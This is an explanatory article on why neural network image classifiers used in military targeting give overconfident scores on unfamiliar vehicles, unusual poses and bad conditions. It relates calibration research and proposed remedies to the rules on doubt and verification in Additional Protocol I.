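# Overconfident neural network outputs on unfamiliar and deceptive battlefield inputs

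## What a confidence score measures and what the law says about doubt

Armed forces use neural networks to recognise vehicles, weapons and people in pictures from drones and other sensors. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Engineers feed it thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. A network used for recognition is a classifier, which means it assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It also gives that label a confidence score between 0 and 1.

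A hypothetical drone has a classifier with six labels: tank, armoured personnel carrier, rocket launcher, lorry, bus and car. It flies over a truck-mounted rig for drilling water wells. The rig's folded mast lies along the truck bed much as launch tubes would, and the training images included no such machine. The classifier labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.98. Whether anyone may attack based on that score depends on what it measures and on what the law requires of an attacker who could be mistaken about a target.

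### From image to score

The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each label. These raw numbers are the logits. A logit can be negative, has no upper limit and has no unit, so on its own it is hard to interpret. A formula called softmax converts the logits into scores. For a list of n labels with logits z₁ to zₙ, the score of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

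where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual procedure: the label with the largest logit becomes the prediction, and its softmax output becomes the confidence score. Here is the calculation for a smaller classifier with three labels and logits of 5, 2 and 1.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Score |
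|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 5 | 148.41 | 0.936 |
| Lorry | 2 | 7.39 | 0.047 |
| Bus | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 |
| Total | | 158.52 | 1.000 |

The scores depend only on the gaps between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table gives −5, −8 and −9 and leaves the scores unchanged. If a logit is treated as a rough measure of how well the image fits a label, then an image that fits "rocket launcher" well and one that fits all three labels badly can both score 0.936, provided the leading label is ahead by the same margin. For the drone, a score of 0.98 means that the exponential of the "rocket launcher" logit was 49 times the sum of the exponentials for the other five labels.

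Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 leaves the labels in the same order but raises the top score from 0.936 to 0.997. Anything about an input that scales up the logits therefore pushes the top score towards 1. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a common family of networks, this happens as inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

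### The closed list of labels

The scores always sum to 1 because the denominator adds up all the exponentials. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise defines a classifier as a function from inputs to lists of non-negative numbers, one for each label, that total 1. The drone's list has no entry for a drilling rig or for "none of these", so the scores for tank, launcher, lorry and the other labels must sum to 1 even if the object is none of them.

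Requiring the scores to sum to one does not by itself force a high score. With six labels, the top score can be as low as one sixth, and a classifier that spread its scores evenly whenever it was shown an unfamiliar machine would give a usable warning. Neither softmax nor ordinary training, which uses only images that belong to one of the labels, makes a classifier do this. Designers can add an "other" label, but they then have to collect examples of other things to train the classifier on and guess which other things the drone will come across.

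Hein and colleagues describe the softmax output as an estimate of the probability of each label given the input. This is correct if the probabilities are understood to cover only the listed labels. The probability that a machine is a rocket launcher is the probability that it is a launcher given that it is on the list, multiplied by the probability that it is on the list. The score is at best an estimate of the first factor, and the classifier's output provides no estimate of the second. If the score were 0.98 and an analyst looking at the same picture thought there was a 50% chance that the machine was not on the list, the probability of a launcher would be 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49.

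### Calibration

Even for objects on the list, how far to trust a score of 0.98 depends on how often labels with similar scores have been right. A classifier is well calibrated when its scores match its accuracy. In an example from Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 labels with a score of 0.8 should be right. To check calibration, engineers run the classifier on images whose true labels they know, sort the results into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct labels. If 200 images fall in the top bin with an average score of 0.96, and 170 of the labels are right, the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.11. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of images in each. A classifier is overconfident when its scores are higher than its accuracy.

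Engineers nearly always check calibration on images that resemble the training data, partly because they have true labels for those images. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. A calibration figure holds only for a particular mix of inputs, because how often a label with a given score is right depends on that mix as well as on the classifier.

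An example from the legal literature makes this easy to compute. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, writing in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), imagines a drone that correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99% of the time but also takes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Send it over 100 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, and it will label 99 vehicles and 10 buses "armoured vehicle", so about 91% of those labels are right. Over 100 armoured vehicles and 1,000 buses it will label 99 vehicles and 100 buses that way, and slightly more than half the labels are wrong. The software is identical in both places. (Trumbull's own remedy is to restrict when and where the drone flies, for instance at night and away from schools.)

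Calibration on familiar data has improved. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a then-modern 110-layer network had an average score well above its accuracy, while the two had matched closely in a small network of an older design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that by 2021 some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. This removes one source of error for tanks and lorries that look like those in the training set. But the classifier has no correct label for a drilling rig, so any label it gives one is wrong, whatever the score.

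### Persons, objects and verification

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight, allows them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Its main rules on targeting are in a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. This section follows the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Three of the treaty's provisions are relevant to the drone.

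Under Article 50(1), a civilian is anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, and in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". The drafters deliberately chose "considered" over "presumed", as Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan point out in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025), though lawyers still call the rule the presumption of civilian status. The rule has no exceptions for particular kinds of people or places.

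The rule on doubt is narrower for objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. All other objects are civilian. Article 52(3) applies only when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, house or school, to contribute to military action. The attacker must then presume that the object is not being used in this way.

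Suppose an analyst recognises the drilling rig and suspects that soldiers are using it to dig fighting positions. That is doubt about the use of a civilian object, and Article 52(3) plainly applies. The classifier's mistake is different. An attacker who accepts its label thinks the rig is a rocket launcher, which is military by its nature, and so never considers whether a civilian machine has a military use. Read literally, Article 52(3) does not cover doubt about what an object is. Trumbull reads the law more broadly and treats misidentification by a weapon as a possible problem under Articles 50 and 52 together. Article 50(1) applies in full to the drillers standing beside the rig.

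Article 57(2)(a)(i) closes much of the gap. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and neither a civilian nor a civilian object. This duty covers every kind of object and applies whether or not anyone feels doubt. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. For a parked machine that threatens nobody, it could well include a second pass from another angle, or a few minutes spent watching what the crew does with the mast. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

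The Protocol binds 174 states but not the United States, as Michael Schmitt of the US Military Academy at West Point noted in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023). The practical gap is smaller than this suggests, because the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has required American commanders since a 2023 revision to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The United States is also a party to the 1996 mines protocol, which repeats the wording of Article 52(3). This is relevant here because a mine strikes whatever sets it off.

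None of these provisions defines doubt or sets a numerical threshold for it. The law does not require absolute certainty, and states disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack.

### The confidence rule

A system that acts on labels needs a threshold, the score at or above which it acts, and somebody has to choose it. At first the threshold is only an engineering setting that trades missed targets against false alarms. It becomes a legal claim when people, following a commander, a manual or habit, take a score at or above it to mean that there is no doubt. This is the confidence rule. Under this rule, with the threshold at 0.95, the rig's score of 0.98 would settle its status, and the analyst would have no doubt left to which the presumption or the duty of verification could apply.

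The rule has some appeal. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that using AI in targeting means converting qualitative legal judgements into quantitative parameters, and expects the law itself to become more "objective" in the process. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) had already described, and rejected, a similar tendency among lawyers to treat the certainty an attacker needs as a particular threshold. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which addresses whether the imagery behind a targeting decision is authentic, comes closer to a numerical standard. It argues that the law's standard of proof is not a fixed number, but that a calibrated confidence statement is the best way to put it into practice. Someone who accepted that for an image's authenticity could easily come to accept it for the image's contents.

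A confidence score could play this part in two kinds of system. One is the autonomous weapon system, which the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Sensor readings that match a stored target profile trigger the strike. Such weapons need not use AI, and most now in service work against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. Where a neural network does the matching, though, its confidence threshold is the last check before the weapon strikes, and nobody looks at the object. The commander would have to adopt that threshold at activation, for every object the weapon might meet in flight. The ICRC rejects this when the targets are people, because it holds that assessments of a person's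 status cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile.

The other kind is the decision-support tool, which recommends targets to people and leaves the attack to them. Vestner lists several recognition systems that could supply information for such recommendations, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, which detects, classifies and tracks objects in drone video, and ATLAS, a targeting aid that the US Army has shown on its Abrams tank. Some designs feed the score for the type of object directly into a further judgement. The system in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) combines a classifier's probabilities over a list of military and civilian aircraft types with the aircraft's behaviour to estimate whether it is hostile. It rates an airliner that is not attacking as non-hostile and an attacking fighter as probably hostile.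 A mistake about the type therefore carries over into the estimate of intent.

With these tools, the law still applies to the person who decides, but the confidence rule's influence is harder to see. An analyst sees a box around the rig marked "rocket launcher 0.98" and moves on to the next one. Vestner lists this over-reliance, known as automation bias, among the main difficulties of using AI in targeting. A threshold can also filter objects before the analyst sees anything. If the software shows only objects that score above 0.95, the rig appears as one of several strong candidates, and the analyst may never learn that someone chose the cut-off or what images they used to choose it.

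## How a network becomes confident about inputs unlike its training data

The network scored the drilling rig 0.98 as a rocket launcher, although no training image showed a drilling rig. Engineers call an input like this out-of-distribution because it lies outside the range of objects and conditions in the training data. High scores are common for such inputs, even though training does little to constrain the network's output for them.

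A network becomes confident about unfamiliar inputs partly because of its geometry. Hein and colleagues proved this, though strictly only for inputs that no camera can produce. The other reason applies to ordinary inputs too. A network learns whatever features separate its labels from one another, and an unfamiliar object can have the same features. Shared features matter more for the rig, but the geometry shows why the obvious repairs to a confidence score fail.

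### Straight lines that run to infinity

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned offsets and passes the results through these units. For any image, some units are on, meaning they receive a positive number, and the others are off. If the image changes slightly and no unit switches, the whole network amounts to one multiplication and one addition, so every logit changes linearly.

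The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into regions. For an input of only two numbers, the regions are polygons that together cover an infinite plane. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many polygons, and some of them must extend to infinity. The same reasoning holds for a real image, which has thousands of numbers.

Now take an input x and multiply all its numbers by a factor α that keeps growing. The input moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it can never come back, and there are only finitely many regions to cross. Sooner or later the input enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of label k is

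zₖ = α·sₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the offset aₖ are fixed numbers. The offsets stay put while α grows, so the label with the steepest slope eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over every other label keeps widening. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the top score climbs towards 1.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights within any region. Under this condition, for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α and a label k such that the score of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. The score tends to 1 as α grows without limit. The exceptions are inputs for which two labels tie exactly for the steepest slope, and these take up no volume. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break the condition unless its output were constant. If it did so in one region, the theorem would still apply in the others.

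The logits from the earlier three-label calculation show how quickly this works. With the offsets at zero, multiplying the input multiplies the logits.

| Factor α | Logits (launcher, lorry, bus) | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 10, 4, 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 15, 6, 3 | 0.9999 |

The network labels the input "rocket launcher" because that class's score rises fastest in the input's direction, whether or not the input resembles a launcher.

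### Repairs that leave the problem in place

Engineers often correct scores that run too high with temperature scaling, a calibration method that Guo and colleagues studied. It divides every logit by a fixed number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 3, the logits 15, 6 and 3 return to 5, 2 and 1, and the score drops from 0.9999 to 0.936. But at α = 9 the logits are 45, 18 and 9, and dividing by 3 gives 15, 6 and 3, so the score is 0.9999 again. A larger T only raises the α at which the score becomes too high, and it also lowers the scores of real launchers. Engineers choose T using familiar images, so the procedure does not account for inputs far from them.

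In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trained a network to tell apart two easily confused kinds of photograph, then gave it random noise multiplied by 100. The network's average confidence in its chosen label was 98.9%, or 97.6% after temperature scaling. With two labels, complete uncertainty would be 50%.

Having the system decline to label inputs that score below a threshold does not help either, because an input far from the training data scores close to 1 and passes. Adding an ordinary "none of these" label is no guarantee, because its score has a slope like any other label's, and in some directions another label's score will rise faster.

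Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit by adding up contributions from stored training examples, and each contribution shrinks rapidly as the input moves away from its example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so a classifier with six labels would give each a score of about one sixth. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with a formula for how far an input must be from the examples for the scores to be nearly even. They used the result to show that a classifier can give even scores on unfamiliar inputs, and called achieving this in a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

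### Images have edges

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image multiplied by a large enough factor is no longer a valid image. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to anything a drone's camera could record.

The effect also occurs when inputs stay within the permitted range of brightness. Hein and colleagues trained four networks on standard collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of photographs. They multiplied random noise until each network's top score reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, about 8 and 10 for the two photograph networks, and 28 for the house-number network. When they cut the results back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of them still scored above 95% in every network. At a factor of 8, this leaves about seven in eight pixel values at full brightness, so the picture is almost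 blank and white.

The proof also depends on the network's design. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so the top score cannot approach 1. Batch normalisation, a common alternative, does not bound the logits. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for idealised, infinitely wide networks, that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network is enough to bound its expected output. In their tests on small networks, the output of a plain ReLU network continued in a straight line beyond its training data, while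 the outputs of versions with layer normalisation levelled off.

A network with bounded logits can still give a very high softmax score. With six labels, a logit 5.5 higher than each of the others gives a score of about 0.98. Layer normalisation therefore stops confidence from approaching 1 as an input is scaled up without bound, but the network may still be overconfident about an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar machine.

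### Features that an unfamiliar object shares

Just before the logits, a network computes a list of numbers that measure how strongly various learned features are present in the image. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers plus an offset. Real features rarely have simple names, but suppose the drone's classifier has three that do, three labels, and offsets of zero. The numbers in this example are invented.

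| Feature | Strength in the rig's image | Weight for launcher | Weight for lorry | Weight for bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tubes along the bed | 0.85 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| Separate cab | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row of side windows | 0 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| Resulting logit | | 6.10 | 2.15 | −0.70 |

Softmax turns these logits into 0.98 for "rocket launcher". That score comes almost entirely from the folded mast. Long tubes on a truck bed reliably distinguished launchers from lorries and buses in the training images, so the network learned a large weight for that feature. It has no feature for a drill bit or a mud pump because neither would have helped separate the three labels. If the crew raised the mast and the tube feature fell to zero, the same machine would score 0.79 as a lorry.

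Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. A method that looks for unusual features picked out the dogs barely better than guessing (it scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5).

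Some of the missing information may be present earlier in the network and then get lost. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training leaves small weights on features that do not help to separate the training labels. An earlier layer may then respond to an unusual feature of the rig, but the small weights on that feature almost eliminate its effect on the output.

The most dangerous unfamiliar objects are therefore the ones that most resemble a category the network was trained on. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble trained ones tend to get the trained label with high confidence. A cow in a field would probably cause the drone less trouble than a drilling rig, a crane lorry or a truck carrying pipes.

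*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was an early demonstration that networks can be highly confident about images unlike their training data. A program generated random images, kept those that a network classified with the most confidence, altered them at random and repeated the process. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced patterns like television static that the network classified as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static, and its median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds. For images built from regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

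Few people would recognise anything in these pictures, but many contain part of the object the network named. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the score slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search only had to produce features that distinguish one label from the others, not the rest of the object. A network of this kind draws boundaries between labels, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the area that real examples occupy. A year later, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting low-scoring images helped somewhat but did not deal with pictures like these.

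Because the program searched for failures, the experiment does not measure how often a network gives an ordinary unfamiliar object a high confidence score. Measuring that requires testing the network on pictures unrelated to its training data and not chosen to fool it.

### Training on things that are not on the list

Hein and colleagues did this while testing their own remedy. Their method makes half of the images in each training batch noise and penalises the network unless it spreads its scores for them evenly over the labels. A stronger version searches around each noise image for a slightly altered one that the network gives a higher score, and applies the penalty to that image instead. The table gives results for a network with ten labels for animals and vehicles, before and after the stronger version. The last two columns use a threshold that 95% of images of the kinds it was trained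 on would pass.

| Images shown | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, with remedy | Share passing, ordinary training | Share passing, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten taught kinds | 0.949 | 0.948 | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| A hundred other kinds of object | 0.764 | 0.764 | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 | 66.7% | 67.7% |
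| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.112 | 100.0% | 0.8% |

The remedy does not reduce accuracy, and it works extremely well on noise. It also helps a great deal with images of house numbers. It does not help with photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, about seven in ten of which still pass the threshold. Hein and colleagues note that scores are harder to bring down when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the familiar ones. This is to be expected if shared features are the cause, since noise contains no tubes or cabs. The rig is more like the photographs than the noise, so the remedy is unlikely to help with it.

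The theorem still applies to a network trained with the remedy. The network reached 99.9% confidence on noise when the researchers scaled the noise far enough, though the median scaling factor required rose from about 8 to 45.

Designers can also train a network on real photographs of other things under a separate label. Nguyen and colleagues tried an early form of this by adding their unrecognisable images to the training set under a new "fooling" label. This failed for the digit network, because the program could still breed new images that scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. For the network trained on photographs, the median score of newly bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. That network had learned to recognise the style of the bred images. It put 45 of 70 pictures made with the same image generator under the new label, although people had bred these to be recognisable.

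Rashid and colleagues redesigned the extra label so that it has the largest logit far from the training data. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with every weight positive, whereas an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features themselves. If a launcher's logit starts at 5 and the extra label's at 1, then scaling the features by 4 gives 20 against 16, and scaling them by 6 gives 30 against 36. Scaling them further widens the extra label's lead. They proved that in a ReLU network, moving far enough in almost any direction makes the extra label's logit the largest. In tests with inputs very far from the data, none passed a threshold like the one above, whereas results with the ordinary "none" label varied wildly from one training run to the next.

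On more realistic images the improvement is large but incomplete, and the ordinary "none" label does about as well. Both kinds of network had 300,000 other images to learn from. With ten taught labels, 51% of unfamiliar images passed the threshold under ordinary training and 6% with the redesigned label. With a hundred taught labels, the figures were 77% and 26%. The figures average six test sets, two of them noise, so the share for photographs of real objects could well be higher. The extra training images would also be of limited help with a rig that resembled none of them.

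Bayesian methods leave the list of labels alone and change how the network uses its weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible values and averages over them. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that it can be enough to do this in the last layer only, which can be added to a finished network without retraining it. For two labels, the logit becomes approximately

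z = m / √(1 + (π/8)·v)

where m is the average logit and v is its variance, a measure of how much the plausible weights disagree. When an input moves far out, m grows in proportion to the distance and v to its square. The square root therefore grows as fast as m, and z levels off instead of running away.

In their two-label test on scaled noise, the average score fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost exactly an even split between the labels. But scores on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The proof covers only two labels. The method usually worked with ten labels too, lowering the score on scaled noise from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on photographs. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it left the score at 99.9%, and they had to apply a version that needs more computation to every layer to bring it down to 55.6%. When the photograph network was shown unscaled images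 of house numbers, its score fell from 62.5% to 45.9%.

Ordinary training also inflates the scores. For each image, the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, where the first belongs to the correct label, the penalty is 0.066. Doubling the logits cuts it to 0.003, so training keeps increasing them long after the label is correct. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) identifies this growth as a cause of overconfidence on unfamiliar images. Its method removes the incentive by holding the overall size of the logits constant during training, and the resulting scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images better. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) has the network assign belief to sets of labels, such as "launcher or lorry", without dividing it between the individual labels.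 This represents doubt better than a single score does, but the sets still contain only labels used in training, so none can include an untaught object such as a drilling rig.

Li and colleagues object to all of these remedies, including the extra label, the Bayesian methods and the use of other images in training. They argue that a classifier can report which of its labels fits best and how close the others came, but that this doesn't show whether the input came from a different source than the training data. This seems to be the right explanation for why no remedy gives a guarantee. The remedies are still useful, since a fall from 51% to 6% would spare an analyst many false reports of launchers.

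### Newer networks

Most of the experiments so far used small images and networks that are now old. More recent work suggests that the problem is smaller but persists. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still produce a long tail of overconfident scores on plainly unfamiliar images. The paper's training method shrinks this tail, including for networks trained on ImageNet.

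Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, have become a standard design for image recognition. Li and colleagues tested two of them and two older networks, all trained on ImageNet. They gave each network an unrealistic advantage by training a simple second classifier on its features for both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not separate the two cleanly on the harder collections. For some unfamiliar objects, then, the features do not hold enough information to distinguish them from familiar ones, and no better method of scoring those features could make up for that.

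A drone may have to run a large network on a small computer, so engineers often shrink networks by storing their numbers with fewer digits, a step called quantisation. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantised several small vision transformers and measured how well the softmax score still separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs. At 4 bits per number, two networks that had first trained on a very large image collection lost 15.0 and 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, while their counterparts without the extra training data lost 9.5 and 12.0. The network that lost 15.0 was also the best calibrated of the group on familiar images at every level of compression, so checking only its calibration would not have revealed the loss.

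Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. Such a model can compare an image with any written description, so an operator could add "water-drilling rig" to the list by typing it. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore counts a concept as out-of-distribution for a particular model when the similarity between the image and the concept's description does not exceed that model's recognition threshold, rather than whenever the concept is missing from a fixed list. The ability to add descriptions helps the drone only if someone thinks of drilling rigs beforehand.

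*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether 16 vision-language models abstain when they should. It used 1,404 pairs of short physics videos in which one change, such as hiding part of the scene, made the outcome impossible to determine. The best model scored 0.292 on a measure that requires both answering when possible and abstaining when not. The models answered unanswerable questions even though the researchers could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a question had an answer, scoring up to 0.91 where guessing scores 0.5. The models were about four times as likely to notice an impossibility in text as missing evidence in a picture.

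Guessing where a hidden ball will land is quite different from naming a vehicle, so this is indirect evidence about the rig. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a closer test, in which every multiple-choice question about an image includes "None of the above", and in one set of questions that is the only correct answer. An armed force could run the same test on its own drone footage before relying on such a model. It could use pictures of rigs, cranes and pipe trucks, and offer only military labels and "None of the above" as answers.

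## New vehicles, unusual viewpoints, bad weather and failing sensors

The drilling rig is unfamiliar to the classifier because no label fits it. An ordinary lorry has a label, but it can also fall outside the training distribution, for instance if snow covers it, or if the drone is directly overhead and all the training images came from the side. Engineers distinguish a new-class shift, in which the object fits none of the taught labels, from a changed-conditions shift, in which the weather, viewing angle or sensor has changed how a taught kind of object looks. Technical papers usually call these semantic shift and covariate shift.

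A good classifier would still label a snow-covered lorry "lorry", perhaps with a lower score than usual. None of its labels is correct for the rig, so the best possible output is a low score for every label.

A threshold protects people only if scores drop when the labels become unreliable. Suppose a drone reports 100 objects with scores above its threshold in clear weather, and 96 of the labels are right. If the scores fall along with the accuracy in snow, the drone might report 30 objects and get 28 right, and the army would miss some targets. If the scores stay high, the drone might still report 100 objects but get only 40 right, and its operator would see much the same screen as on the clear day.

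### Vehicles that fit no label

Armies field new vehicles, and civilians bolt all sorts of equipment onto trucks. If a classifier wasn't trained on a type of object, any label it gives that object is wrong, yet its confidence score can easily be high. In a test by Hein and colleagues, about seven in ten photographs of such objects passed the threshold.

Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. If the classifier labels a self-propelled gun missing from its training data as a "tank", the label is wrong but the object is still military. If it labels the gun as a "lorry", the army loses a target. If it labels a drilling rig as a "rocket launcher", it puts civilians in danger. An ordinary accuracy figure weights all three errors equally, so a commander worried about the law would need a separate count of civilian objects given military labels.

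Testers can mix taught and untaught objects and count every label on an untaught one as a mistake. Often they report only the scores for untaught objects, because those objects have no correct label to compare with. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used the mixed test on DNA in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from short genetic sequences, with about 80% accuracy, and then added sequences from 60 other kinds. Even with the best method they compared, less than 65% of the labels that passed a confidence threshold of 0.9 were correct. The exact share depends on how many untaught sequences are in the mix, just as a drone's errors depend on how many drilling rigs are in the area.

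Added equipment makes the two kinds of shift harder to tell apart. If the drone's designers meant "lorry" to cover any truck, the rig is a lorry in an unusual configuration and the classifier had a correct label available. If they meant only trucks with a cargo bed, no label fits the rig. The image and the 0.98 score are the same in both cases. The distinction helps engineers decide which images to collect, but the network has no access to it.

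The war in Ukraine raised a similar question. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, the project's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The label "tank" would suit such a wreck in a count of Russian losses but not in a list of targets, since destroying it again would hardly offer the definite military advantage that Article 52(2) requires.

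### How conditions change the picture

Snow hides edges and markings and turns the ground white. Dust, smoke and fog lower the contrast and may completely hide part of a vehicle. At night an ordinary camera receives little light, and amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. An army may then switch to a thermal camera, which records heat, so a lorry looks quite different when its engine is warm than when it is cold. Vibration and poor focus blur fine detail. A damaged sensor or a weak radio link can leave blank rows or blocks in the image. A new viewing angle shows different surfaces of the vehicle and a different outline.

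Such changes can raise or lower a score. The three-label classifier with invented weights, used earlier to explain the rig's score, shows how. Its features are long tubes along the bed, a separate cab and a row of side windows. The table gives invented feature strengths for three views of the same empty flatbed lorry. In the last view, the drone is overhead, snow hides most of the cab, and more snow has settled in the long gaps between the planks of the bed.

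| View of the lorry | Tubes | Cab | Windows | Label and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, from the side | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lorry, 0.79 |
| Thick fog, from the side | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Lorry, 0.38 |
| Snow, from overhead | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Rocket launcher, 0.98 |

Fog weakens the features that the network relies on, so the scores even out, the top score falls below the 0.95 threshold, and the label is rejected. Snow on the planks creates a feature that belongs to another label, so the network gives the wrong label with a higher score than it gave the right one on the clear day. Experiments are needed to determine how often real conditions act like the fog and how often they act like the snow.

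### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured the effect of viewing angle alone. They took detailed three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, 20 of them vehicles, and used graphics software to produce images of each from any angle against a plain background. The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. On ordinary views, with the object upright and turned in steps of 30°, it was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence score of 0.78.

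They then turned and moved each object at random. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of the images. A drone would do far better in practice, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects so distant that they looked tiny. In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, the researchers started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one thing at a time.

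| Change to the object | Share of random changes that caused an error | Smallest change that typically caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 83% | 8.0° |
| Rolling sideways | 81% | 9.2° |
| Moving nearer or further away | 81% | 5.4% change in size |

Some of the starting poses were unusual, so the network probably looks more fragile than it would be with upright vehicles. Still, these are small angles. When a drone flying at 20 metres a second has just passed over a lorry at a height of 300 metres, its view of the lorry shifts by almost 4° every second. An operator could compare labels over several seconds of video and treat a label that keeps changing as a warning.

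The scores did fall, to a median of 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones. But accuracy was only 3%, far below even a typical score of about 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed most of the errors, along with most of the correct labels. Wrong labels with scores of at least 0.7 still turned up at every angle and distance, and the typical object received 240 different ones.

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.9 and gave them to two other networks trained on the same photographs. Both mislabelled more than 99% of the images, but their wrong labels matched Inception-v3's in only 10% of one network's errors and 28% of the other's. A second network would therefore rarely have given the right label, but its disagreement with Inception-v3 would usually have shown that something was wrong.

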